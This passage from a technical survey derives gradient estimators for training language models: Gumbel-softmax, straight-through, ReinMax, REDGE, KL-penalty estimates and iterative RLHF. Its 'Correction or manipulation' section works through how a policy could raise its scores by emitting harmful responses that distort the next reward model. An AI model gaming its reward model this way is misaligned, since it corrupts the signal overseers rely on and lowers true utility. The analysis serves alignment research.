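The probabilities are exactly those of softmax. $e^{-(z_i+G_i)}$ is distributed like the waiting time for an event with rate $e^{z_i}$. The largest $z_i+G_i$ corresponds to the shortest wait, and the probability that event $i$ comes first is its share of the total rate, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

In the running example, responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so we can take their logits to be −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Adding noise of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2 gives totals of −0.59, −0.70 and −0.41. C has the highest total, so the policy draws C, which has a reward of 2.

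If this noise stays fixed and A's logit rises by 0.1, A's total becomes −0.49, C is still the largest, and the reward doesn't change. If the logit rises by 0.2, A's total becomes the largest and the reward drops to 1. The derivative of the reward is therefore zero everywhere except at the point where the choice switches from C to A, where it doesn't exist. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, describes the same obstacle for language models that choose a parse tree with an argmax. Gourevitch and colleagues explain that the problem extends beyond Gumbel noise, because functions that turn continuous noise into discrete choices typically have flat stretches separated by jumps.

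The true gradient again comes from the jumps. If A's logit rises by a small amount $h$, the choice switches from B to A in $0.15h$ of draws, raising the reward by 1 each time, and from C to A in $0.10h$ of draws, lowering it by 1 each time. The average reward rises by $0.05h$, which matches the exact gradient for A. *NeuroMAS* (2026) trains systems of several language models with the score-function method, and cites the lack of a usable derivative through sampled tokens as the reason.

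### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Gumbel-softmax replaces the argmax with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

$$w=\operatorname{softmax}\big((z+G)/\tau\big).$$

The result is a list of weights instead of a single token. With the noise above, the weights for A, B and C are (0.32, 0.29, 0.39) at $\tau=1$ and (0.13, 0.04, 0.83) at $\tau=0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, they approach (0, 0, 1), which represents the token actually drawn, C.

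At any positive temperature the weights are differentiable, so the reparameterised gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward for these mixtures, but a biased one for real tokens. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but usually adds noise.

Suppose the policy chooses between two equally likely tokens with rewards 1 and 0, and the reward of a mixture is its weight on the better token. The true gradient for the better token's logit is 0.25.

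| Temperature | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 4.1 |

At a temperature of 0.01, most draws give an estimate close to zero, but a near-tie between the two tokens can give one as high as 25. The score-function estimate has a variance of 0.06 without a baseline, and with a baseline of 0.5 it equals 0.25 in every sample. This small example favours the score-function method because there is only one choice to credit, but it shows that a relaxation can be both biased and noisier than REINFORCE.

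Bias can also build up over a sequence. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) tested Gumbel-softmax in simulations that run for many time steps. At $\tau=1$, the individual estimates stayed close together, but their average drifted further from the true gradient with each step. A language model also feeds each token into the next step, so the bias could grow in the same way over long responses.

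### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator avoids scoring mixtures by drawing a real token and scoring that. In the backward pass, however, it uses the derivative of the token probabilities as if they had been the reward model's input. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) attributes the estimator's bias to approximating the derivative of the sampling step by the identity matrix.

Let $s_i$ be the slope of the reward, at the sampled token, in the direction of token $i$. The straight-through estimate for logit $i$ is

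$$p_i\Big(s_i-\sum_j p_j s_j\Big).$$

The true gradient is $p_i(r_i-J)$, so the estimate uses the slopes in place of the rewards. The estimate is right if the slopes correctly predict how replacing the sampled token with each of the others would change the reward.

They may not, because the rewards of real tokens do not determine the slopes between them. In the running example, let $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ be the weights of A, B and C in a mixture. One formula that assigns a reward to every mixture is $w_A+2w_C$. Its slopes are 1, 0 and 2 everywhere, so the straight-through estimate is exact in every sample. Another is $w_A^2+2w_C^2$, which also gives A, B and C their correct rewards of 1, 0 and 2. With this second formula, the estimate averages (0.17, −0.20, 0.03), while the true gradient is (0.05, −0.27, 0.22). Training would raise A the most and barely raise C, the best response.

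Gourevitch and colleagues show that this affects a standard benchmark. The task is to set 128 binary variables so as to minimise their average distance from 0.45, raised to some power. The straight-through estimator stopped improving well short of the optimum. When they replaced the objective with a linear formula that has the same value at every binary setting, the straight-through estimator did better than all the other estimators they tested.

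A popular variant draws the token with Gumbel noise and uses the Gumbel-softmax derivative in the backward pass. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a study of image generation, finds a bias proportional to the mismatch between the inputs used in the two passes. In the earlier draw at $\tau=1$, the forward pass would use C alone, while the backward pass would treat the input as a mixture with 39% of its weight on C.

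### ReinMax

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, worked out what the straight-through estimator approximates. The true gradient depends on differences between rewards:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\sum_j p_j\,(r_i-r_j).$$

Averaged over draws, the straight-through estimator replaces each difference $r_i-r_j$ with a straight-line prediction from the slope at token $j$. Liu and colleagues' ReinMax method instead uses the average of the slopes at tokens $i$ and $j$. The prediction is then exact whenever the formula for mixtures is quadratic, and it needs no second derivatives.

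For the formula $w_A^2+2w_C^2$, ReinMax therefore gives the correct average, (0.05, −0.27, 0.22). Its three possible estimates are (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) for a draw of A, zero for B and (−1.0, −0.6, 1.6) for C. These are the same as the score-function estimates without a baseline, so ReinMax has the same variance here. Slopes reduce noise only if they contain information about responses that the policy did not draw, and here the slope at each response reflects only that response's own reward, which the score-function method already uses.

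ReinMax can also be wrong when the formula is not quadratic. With $w_A+2w_C^3$, its average estimate for A is −0.05 instead of +0.05.

Liu and colleagues tested ReinMax on small models that make discrete choices internally. The ListOps task requires a model to work out the structure of nested list operations. The autoencoders compress images of handwritten digits into discrete codes and reconstruct the images from those codes. The table gives the autoencoders' average training loss over six configurations.

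| Estimator | ListOps test accuracy (%) | Autoencoder loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 66.3 | 116.7 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 67.3 | 105.2 |
| ReinMax | 68.1 | 103.2 |

The ListOps differences are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were as high as 2.5 points. The autoencoder results are clearer. The team also computed the exact gradient for a small autoencoder with 4,096 possible codes, and ReinMax was consistently closer to it in direction than the other approximations.

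Liu and colleagues also compared ReinMax with improved versions of REINFORCE. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, ReinMax reached an autoencoder loss of 107.5, against 115.0 for RODEO, the best REINFORCE-style method in the comparison. But REINFORCE and RODEO outperformed ReinMax on simpler problems with fewer variables or larger batches, which suggests that ReinMax's remaining error is mostly bias. This reversal resembles the crossover that Wei and colleagues found between PPO and GRPO.

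### REDGE, a relaxation based on diffusion

Gourevitch and colleagues propose REDGE, which turns noise into a token gradually. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, normally with a trained network that estimates the clean image. For a token with known logits, no training is necessary. The best estimate of the clean token, given a noisy vector $x_t$, has the exact formula

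$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(z+\alpha_t x_t/\sigma_t^2\big),$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of signal and noise at time $t$. REDGE starts from normally distributed noise, applies a few such steps and differentiates through all of them. With a single step it reduces to the straight-through estimator.

In REDGE, the time of the last noisy stage, $t_1$, acts as the temperature. Gourevitch and colleagues prove that, for almost every value of the starting noise, the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters shrinks to zero as $t_1$ approaches zero. REDGE therefore has the same underlying problem as Gumbel-softmax, and they recommend moderate values of $t_1$, between 0.5 and 0.9.

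One test used a model that fills in Sudoku grids in stages. At each stage, the program used gradient estimates to adjust the model's digit probabilities so that the grid broke fewer rules. Starting from a model that solved about 1% of puzzles, REDGE raised the rate to 89%. The best existing estimators reached the mid-80s, and straight-through did much worse. Starting from a model that solved 90%, a variant called REDGE-Cov reached 93%.

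But other estimators matched or beat REDGE in some experiments. When the team optimised the digit probabilities directly, without the Sudoku model, the best estimators solved well over 90% of puzzles, while REDGE and Gumbel-softmax solved fewer. In a test with an image generator, straight-through matched REDGE, and ReinMax performed worst. The experiments did not include REINFORCE, so they do not show whether REDGE would beat a well-tuned score-function method.

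A model trained on approximate samples can have a low training loss but a much higher loss on exact discrete draws. In one autoencoder test, REDGE with a small $t_1$ and few steps reached a training loss of 87.3 on samples from its own approximate sampler, but its loss on exact draws was 174.5. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax had a loss of about 94.5 on both. With better settings, REDGE's loss on exact draws fell to 94.8.

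### What a text reward model would have to accept

All of these relaxations need the slope of the reward with respect to a token. A reward model normally receives tokens as ID numbers, and the reward has no slope with respect to an ID number. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Backpropagation can reach the embedding, so the gradient has to pass from the reward model to the policy there.

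With Gumbel-softmax, the reward model's input at each position is a weighted average of embeddings. At $\tau=1$ in the running example, this would be 32% A, 29% B and 39% C. The reward model was trained only on real tokens, so its score for such a blend may be meaningless. Ending a response is also awkward, because the end-of-text token can have a weight of 30%, which leaves it unclear whether the response has ended.

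The straight-through estimator scores only real tokens and uses a smooth approximation only for the derivative, as Gourevitch and colleagues did with sampled codes in their image test. It still relies on the slope of the reward to predict the effect of swapping one token for another. If $v$ is the slope of the reward with respect to the input embedding, the predicted effect of replacing token $j$ by token $k$ is $(e_k-e_j)\cdot v$, where $e_j$ and $e_k$ are their embeddings. The method is attractive because one backward pass gives a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. But ordinary reward model training checks scores only at real tokens, so nothing ensures that these predictions are accurate.

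The policy and the reward model must also share a vocabulary. Each of the policy's weights belongs to one of its own tokens, and the program has to multiply that weight by the reward model's embedding for the same token. If "morning" is one token for the policy but two for the reward model, the weight has no single matching embedding. A response made of actual tokens could be converted to text and split again into the reward model's tokens, but that conversion has no derivative.

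Reparameterisation also needs more memory. In reinforcement learning, the policy can generate a response without storing anything for backpropagation. The training program then processes the finished response in one pass, and the reward model needs no backward pass. With reparameterisation, each relaxed token affects every later one, so the program has to store or recompute the intermediate results of the whole generation, as well as those of the reward model. A relaxed response of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 also contains 64 million weights, whereas a sampled response contains 500 token numbers. Cutting the gradient between tokens saves memory but leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

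GRADE and SofT-GRPO nevertheless apply Gumbel-based relaxations to language models, and flow language models avoid the problem by generating continuous vectors.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning for language models already comes close to computing a reparameterised gradient. They say methods without a critic, such as GRPO, work as well as they do because the backward pass contains an approximation to the value gradient, which is the slope of expected future reward with respect to the model's current internal state.

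The argument starts from a case where the two gradients have the same average. Suppose an action is a parameter-dependent mean plus noise with a fixed distribution, as in the example with $y=\mu+\varepsilon$. The normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\varphi(\varepsilon)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\varepsilon\big]=-\int r(\mu+\varepsilon)\,\varphi'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\int r'(\mu+\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[r'(y)\big].$$

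The left side is the score-function gradient and the right side is the reparameterised one. Asadulaev and colleagues prove this for any smooth noise density that vanishes at the boundaries, provided the reward is differentiable.

This equality holds only for averages. In the earlier example both averages were 6, but the variances were 222 and 4. The equality also doesn't hold for tokens. Even if we treat the noisy logits $z+G$ as a continuous action with additive noise, the reward jumps wherever the argmax changes, so it is not differentiable. Another problem is that the paper's version for GRPO multiplies the reward by the advantage, whereas GRPO's gradient contains only the advantage.

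For real language models, Asadulaev and colleagues divide the effect of one position's internal state on the next into two parts. One part passes through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier positions. The other passes through the sampled token, and backpropagation cannot follow it. They call this second part missing, and they bound its size by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log|V|}},$$

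where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For two equally likely tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, the square root is 0.26. For a token that the policy is certain to choose, it is zero. The constant $C$ includes a factor of $1/\tau$ from the relaxation used in the proof, so the bound becomes uninformative as the relaxation approaches real sampling.

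### Whether the missing term causes bias

The plain score-function gradient is unbiased for discrete tokens, as the previous section showed and Liu and colleagues also note, so the missing term is not an error in the reinforcement learning gradient.

In the two-token version of the running example, the true gradient for the logit of "Good" is −0.05, because responses that begin with "Good" have a lower average reward than "Hello there".

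Each choice in this example has its own logits, so there is no attention. The first choice affects the reward only through the sampled token, which is the path that Asadulaev and colleagues call missing. Yet the score-function estimates for the logit of "Good" average to the correct gradient. They are 1.0 for "Good morning", 0 for "Good evening" and −0.5 for "Hello there", and weighting them by their probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives −0.05.

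The score-function method accounts for a token's effect on everything after it by multiplying the gradient of the token's log-probability by the final reward. Adding a derivative through the sampled token would count that effect twice. The method lacks information about how the reward would change for responses it did not sample, which adds variance to its gradient estimate.

The bound therefore compares reinforcement learning with the gradient of a relaxed model, in which mixtures of tokens replace single tokens. That gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient needed for training, so a difference from it does not show an error in reinforcement learning.

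The attention part also has a problem. Asadulaev and colleagues measure it between the final-layer states of successive positions, but in their own equation for a transformer, each layer takes its input from the layer below, so no later position uses a final-layer state. With the tokens held fixed, the derivative between final-layer states is therefore zero. Gradients do pass between positions in lower layers, but they adjust how the policy uses its context when it predicts later tokens.

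The experiments used 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, saved at different stages of its initial training. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. A score based on the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO. Adding the checkpoint's starting reward to the predictor gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward. This is less surprising, because the final reward includes the starting reward.

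These correlations suggest that the score may help developers choose a checkpoint, but they are weak evidence for the explanation. The answer was a single token, so the task could not test how credit passes between tokens. The reward was the model's probability for the correct label, and it can be differentiated without sampling. Asadulaev and colleagues describe the set-up as partly toy-like.

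## Rewards that change when the policy changes

Both gradient derivations assumed that a response's score stays the same when the policy changes. Adding a KL penalty or retraining the reward model on the policy's responses breaks this assumption and adds a term to the gradient. This term averages to zero for the usual KL penalty, but it generally does not for a retrained reward model, and ordinary training leaves it out.

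### The two-term rule

Let $f_\theta(y)$ be a reward whose formula contains the policy's parameters. Its expected value is a sum of products $\pi_\theta(y)f_\theta(y)$, and both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(y)]=\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta f_\theta+\sum_y f_\theta\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta]+\mathbb{E}[f_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta].$$

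The first term measures how the rewards of fixed responses change, and the second is the score-function gradient.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the first term the "path-wise" derivative, as do Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The name is confusing, because no sample is reparameterised here. In the pathwise gradient of the previous section, the response itself moves when the parameters change, whereas $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta]$ holds every response fixed. If the policy does allow reparameterisation, with $y=g(\varepsilon,\theta)$, the first term stays as it is and the derivative through the sample replaces the second:

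$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(y)]+\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_y f_\theta(y)\right].$$

Sometimes the first term is the whole gradient. In the earlier grading example from REAL, the policy is evenly split between grades 4 and 5, and the correct grade is 5. If the policy always writes the same reasoning, every sample has the same reward, so the score-function term averages to zero. But raising the logit of 5 by a small $h$ raises both the average grade and the reward by $0.25h$.

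### The KL penalty in the reward

With a KL penalty, the reward is $r(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. Only $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the first term of the rule is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero, as shown earlier. A program can therefore compute the log-ratio without differentiating it, subtract $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward, and use the ordinary score-function gradient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) writes the gradient of the RLHF objective in this form.

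In the running example, let the reference probabilities of A, B and C be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while the policy's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-ratios are then 0.916, 0 and $-0.916$, and their average under the policy, the KL divergence, is 0.275. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i$ times the difference between that response's log-ratio and 0.275, which gives $(0.321,-0.082,-0.238)$. Since training subtracts the KL penalty, it lowers the logit of A, which is more likely than under the reference, and raises the logit of C, which is less likely. It also raises B's logit slightly, although B already has its reference probability, because this takes more probability from A than from C.

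A continuous policy can also use the slope of the penalty. Suppose the policy samples $y=\mu+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the reference is a standard normal distribution. The log-ratio is $\mu y-\mu^2/2$, and the KL divergence is $\mu^2/2$, with gradient $\mu$. The slope of the log-ratio with respect to $y$ is also $\mu$, so the derivative through the sample equals the KL gradient for every draw. The derivative of the log-ratio with respect to $\mu$, with $y$ held fixed, is $\varepsilon$, which averages to zero and only adds noise. At $\mu=1$, the score-function estimate of the same gradient has a variance of 2.25.

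### The KL penalty in the loss

A program can add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, instead of putting the penalty in the reward, and backpropagate through that estimate. Backpropagation treats the sampled tokens as constants, so it computes only the first term of the two-term rule, which averages to zero when the estimate is the log-ratio.

Practitioners use three estimates, the second and third of which come from a blog post by John Schulman. With $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, they are

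$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

Under the policy, $w$ averages 1, so adding $w-1$ to $k_1$ leaves its average unchanged. Adding this term reduces the variance because $w$ is large where the log-ratio is small.

| Estimate | A | B | C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.916 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.275 | 0.512 |
| k2 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.037 |
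| k3 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.584 | 0.275 | 0.043 |

As a measurement of the KL divergence, k3 is clearly the best of the three: it has the right average and a twelfth of k1's variance. But its derivative at a fixed response is $(1-w)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the average of this is

$$-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

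This is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. For separate logits it equals $\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives $(0.3,0,-0.3)$ in the example.

| Estimate | Place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL gradient | – | 0.321 | −0.082 | −0.238 |
| k1 | Reward | 0.321 | −0.082 | −0.238 |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 | Loss | 0.321 | −0.082 | −0.238 |
| k3 | Loss | 0.300 | 0 | −0.300 |
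| k3 | Reward | 0.021 | −0.082 | 0.062 |

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for the three estimates in the loss. k1 has the right value and k2 has the right gradient, but neither has both. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses an estimate called k3+, which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. All of this assumes that the responses come from the current policy. On older responses k2 is biased too, though generally less than k1 or k3.

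Putting k3 in the loss keeps the policy near the reference, but Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. It comes entirely from the $w-1$ term, which was added only to reduce variance. Multiplying $w-1$ by any number $\lambda$ would leave the estimate's average unchanged but multiply the strength of the penalty by $\lambda$, so $\lambda=0$ would remove the penalty.

The opposite KL also has a different optimum once there is a reward to maximise. At $\beta=1$, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the optimal probabilities are $(0.120,0.066,0.814)$ under the intended penalty and $(0.121,0.113,0.766)$ under the opposite one. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under the intended penalty gives B about once in a billion responses, whereas the one under the opposite penalty gives it 1.5% of the time. This is because the opposite KL heavily penalises nearly dropping any response that the reference gives,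 even a bad one. In small experiments with exact probabilities, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 in the loss converges to this other optimum. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the policy drifted further from the reference, because the updates were pure noise.

### Penalties on separate tokens

Language model software often estimates the KL divergence at each token and adds up the resulting losses. Tang and Munos show that even if the gradients are correct for every token, their sum is only part of the gradient for the whole response, because it ignores how each token affects the KL divergence at later tokens.

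The two-token version of the example has this problem. The reference starts with "Good" with probability 0.8 and then writes "morning" with probability 0.625. The KL divergence is 0.223 for the policy's first choice and 0.103 for its second, which it makes only after "Good". Adding their separate gradients gives $-0.347$ for the logit of "Good", but the true value is $-0.321$. The sum leaves out the 0.026 that comes from incurring the second penalty more often when the policy chooses "Good" more often.

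The error is small here, but a real response can have thousands of later tokens. To correct it, the program weights each token's log-probability gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards, as it would for any reward that arrives during the response. Putting k1 in the reward does this, as long as the program credits each token with the later penalties.

### Training with the different penalties

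Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, putting either k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt and penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1.

With k1 in the loss, training should behave as if there were no penalty, apart from extra noise. Some runs did, but others became unstable, including the Llama runs at all but one penalty strength. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every penalty strength. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

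Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of k3 in the reward. The last row of the gradient table may explain why, because the entry for C has the wrong sign. C is already too rare, but k3 is positive for responses that are too rare as well as too common, so training makes C rarer still. If C's probability fell to 0.01, its k3 would be about 45, and even at a strength of 0.05 the penalty would outweigh C's reward of 2. The penalty would therefore push the policy away faster and faster instead of pulling it back.

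Of the stable combinations, k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. The table shows its average relative advantage for Qwen at a strength of 0.05, with mathematics tests in the first column and college-level physics, chemistry and biology in the second.

| Model | Mathematics (%) | Sciences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21 | 19.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94 | 3.65 |

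The two-term rule also predicts that either estimate will work if the program puts it in both the reward and the loss, because the two terms then add up to the true gradient. In a test with Qwen, both combinations outperformed using k3 in the loss alone, and using k3 in both places gave the best results on the science questions.

The correct gradient performed better in these comparisons, but bias may not explain the whole difference. The comparisons used the same $\beta$ for two penalties that may not restrain the policy equally. Stronger penalties generally lowered performance, so part of k1's advantage could come from a weaker effective penalty. In another experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the model did best with no KL penalty. A fairer comparison would tune $\beta$ separately for each method.

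The penalty was more useful when responses came from outdated weights. None of the four combinations is unbiased in that case, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

### A reward model that follows the policy

Developers who retrain a reward model on the policy's responses, a practice called iterative RLHF, hope to correct its mistakes where the policy now produces most of its text. The new reward model then depends on $\theta$ through its training data. (A critic also changes during training, but it only predicts rewards and is not part of the objective.)

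Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by choosing $\theta$, and the reward model follows by fitting its parameters $\phi$ to the policy's responses. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$ be the reward model's average loss on those responses and $J(\theta,\phi)$ the policy's objective, including any KL penalty. The leader's problem has two levels:

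$$\max_\theta F(\theta)=J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi).$$

For simplicity, the derivation starts with a reward model trained on numerical ratings. Each response has a true utility $U(y)$, and the loss on one response is $\ell(y;\phi)=\tfrac12\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)^2$.

The chain rule splits the gradient into the ordinary policy gradient, which holds $\phi$ fixed, and a part that passes through the reward model:

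$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that a fitted reward model satisfies $\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}=0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-H^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L},$$

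where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\phi$. The policy's parameters enter $\mathcal{L}$ only by changing which responses the reward model trains on, so the remaining derivative has the score-function form:

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top\big].$$

Finally, $\phi$ enters $J$ only through the scores, so $\partial J/\partial\phi$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)$ over the policy's responses. Write $\bar g$ for this average. Putting the pieces together, the extra part of the gradient is

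$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],\qquad s(y)=-\,\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(y).$$

In the two-term rule, the reward is $f_\theta(y)=r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(y)$, and Gauthier and colleagues call $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta]$ the parameter-steering term. It has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with $s(y)$ as an additional reward. $s(y)$ measures how quickly the policy's average score would rise if the reward model's training data contained slightly more of response $y$.

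Ordinary training omits this term because it treats the reward model's parameters as constants. The reward model is retrained later, in a separate program and usually with new human labels, so backpropagation cannot trace how the policy affects the next reward model. Computing the term exactly would also be impractical, because $H$ would have $3.6\times10^{19}$ entries for a reward model with 6 billion parameters, like the one used for InstructGPT.

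### How leaving out the term can cause harm

Suppose a reward model is too simple to distinguish A from C, so it gives both the same adjustable score $\phi$. It always gives B zero. The true utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2. On responses from the starting policy, the best fit is the average utility of A and C, weighted by their probabilities under that policy, which is $\phi=0.9/0.7\approx1.29$.

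| Gradient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.193 | −0.270 | 0.077 |
| Steering term | −0.143 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Total | 0.050 | −0.270 | 0.220 |

The ordinary gradient raises A more than C because A is already more common. Retraining the reward model doesn't help, since A and C still have equal scores afterwards. Training reduces B towards zero and then makes no further improvement, so A stays more common than C. The steering term accounts for how producing more C would raise the next reward model's score for both A and C. Adding this term recovers the exact gradient of true utility, so the policy would move to C.

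Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for the more serious case in which iterative training makes responses worse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, often where that model has little data. Retraining the reward model may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated responses.

A version of this process provably ends at a poor solution. In this version, responses are vectors, the reward model is linear, and the policy always picks the best response to the current reward model. The policy and the reward model then stay on the line set by the reward model's initial weights. The policy converges to a point beyond the best one on that line, and the line almost surely misses the true optimum. The proof establishes that ordinary training can fail, but not that a policy trained with the steering term would succeed.

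### Correction or manipulation

A policy trained with the steering term could raise its future scores by producing better responses or by producing responses that distort the next reward model in its favour. Gauthier and colleagues describe an optimal policy of this kind as naturally self-correcting, but in explaining their theorem they also note that a response gets a bonus if producing it causes the reward model to overestimate that response.

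Under some conditions there is nothing to gain from distortion. Suppose the reward model minimises squared error, has no regularisation and includes a constant that it can add to all its scores. Setting the loss's derivative with respect to that constant to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(y)-U(y)\big]=0$$

for every policy. The policy's average score after retraining therefore equals its true average utility, and maximising one maximises the other. The reward model that confuses A with C has no such constant, but it fits their shared score to their average utility and B's score is correct, so the same equality holds.

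Without that equality, the incentive can reverse. Take a helpful response with a utility of 1 and a harmful one with a utility of $-10$. The reward model has one parameter and scores them $\phi$ and $-\phi$. If the policy gives only the helpful response, retraining sets $\phi=1$ and the average score is 1. If the policy gives the harmful response 19.4% of the time, the best fit is

$$\phi=0.806\times1+0.194\times10=2.75.$$

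The average score rises to $(0.806-0.194)\times2.75=1.68$, while true utility falls to $-1.14$. Training the reward model on the harmful responses produces a large score gap between them and the helpful response, which inflates the helpful response's score. A policy trained with the exact steering term would move towards this mixture, because it has the highest average score of any mixture.

This example meets the paper's mathematical assumptions, so the derivation is correct, but whether the steering term helps depends on what the reward model can represent and how developers fit it. Adding a constant to this reward model would fix the problem, because the model could then score both responses correctly. But a reward model trained on comparisons cannot learn that constant, since it cancels from every difference between scores. Gauthier and colleagues extend the steering formula to comparisons,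 but the guarantee above does not apply to that extension.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The correction that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds a multiple $\gamma$ of the steering reward to the ordinary reward. To avoid computing $H^{-1}$, they make three changes. They replace $H$ by the identity matrix, replace the average gradient $\bar g$ by the gradient for the response itself, and use the current reward model instead of the fully retrained one. With squared error, the correction becomes

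$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2.$$

This "relaxed" correction lowers the reward of any response that the reward model overrates and raises the reward of any that it underrates.

The relaxed correction can have the opposite sign from the exact steering term. In the example with the harmful response, if the starting policy almost always gives the helpful response, then $\phi=1$ and the reward model scores the harmful response $-1$, which is 9 too high. The exact steering term adds 9 to that score, making the harmful response attractive. The relaxed correction at $\gamma=1$ subtracts 9 and recovers the true utility of $-10$. The signs differ because the relaxed correction replaces $\bar g$ with the response's own gradient, which points in the opposite direction here. The approximation is therefore safer than the exact term, but experiments with it test a penalty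 on overrated responses, not a policy that fully anticipates retraining.

The relaxed correction also requires the true utility, which developers do not have. A second version, called lookahead, uses the last update to the reward model to estimate the error. If that update lowered a response's score, lookahead treats the response as still overrated and lowers its reward further.

### Experiments with a known utility

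In the first controlled experiment, a response was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected true utility. True utility had a single sharp peak of height 10, which a linear reward model cannot represent. Over 300 rounds of ordinary training, the policy put more and more of its effort into the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true utility fell. With the relaxed correction, the policy came close to the peak.

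The second experiment used responses of 10 numbers and a small neural network as the reward model. Ordinary training moved towards the peak at first but then drifted away, while FPO reached it. The result held across five random seeds.

The relaxed correction uses the true utility of every response, so its advantage over ordinary training is unsurprising. More usefully, enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the collapse in ordinary training. So did keeping all past training data instead of only the latest 50 examples, although keeping 500 did not help consistently. Both remedies are simpler than FPO and need no access to true utility beyond the labels.

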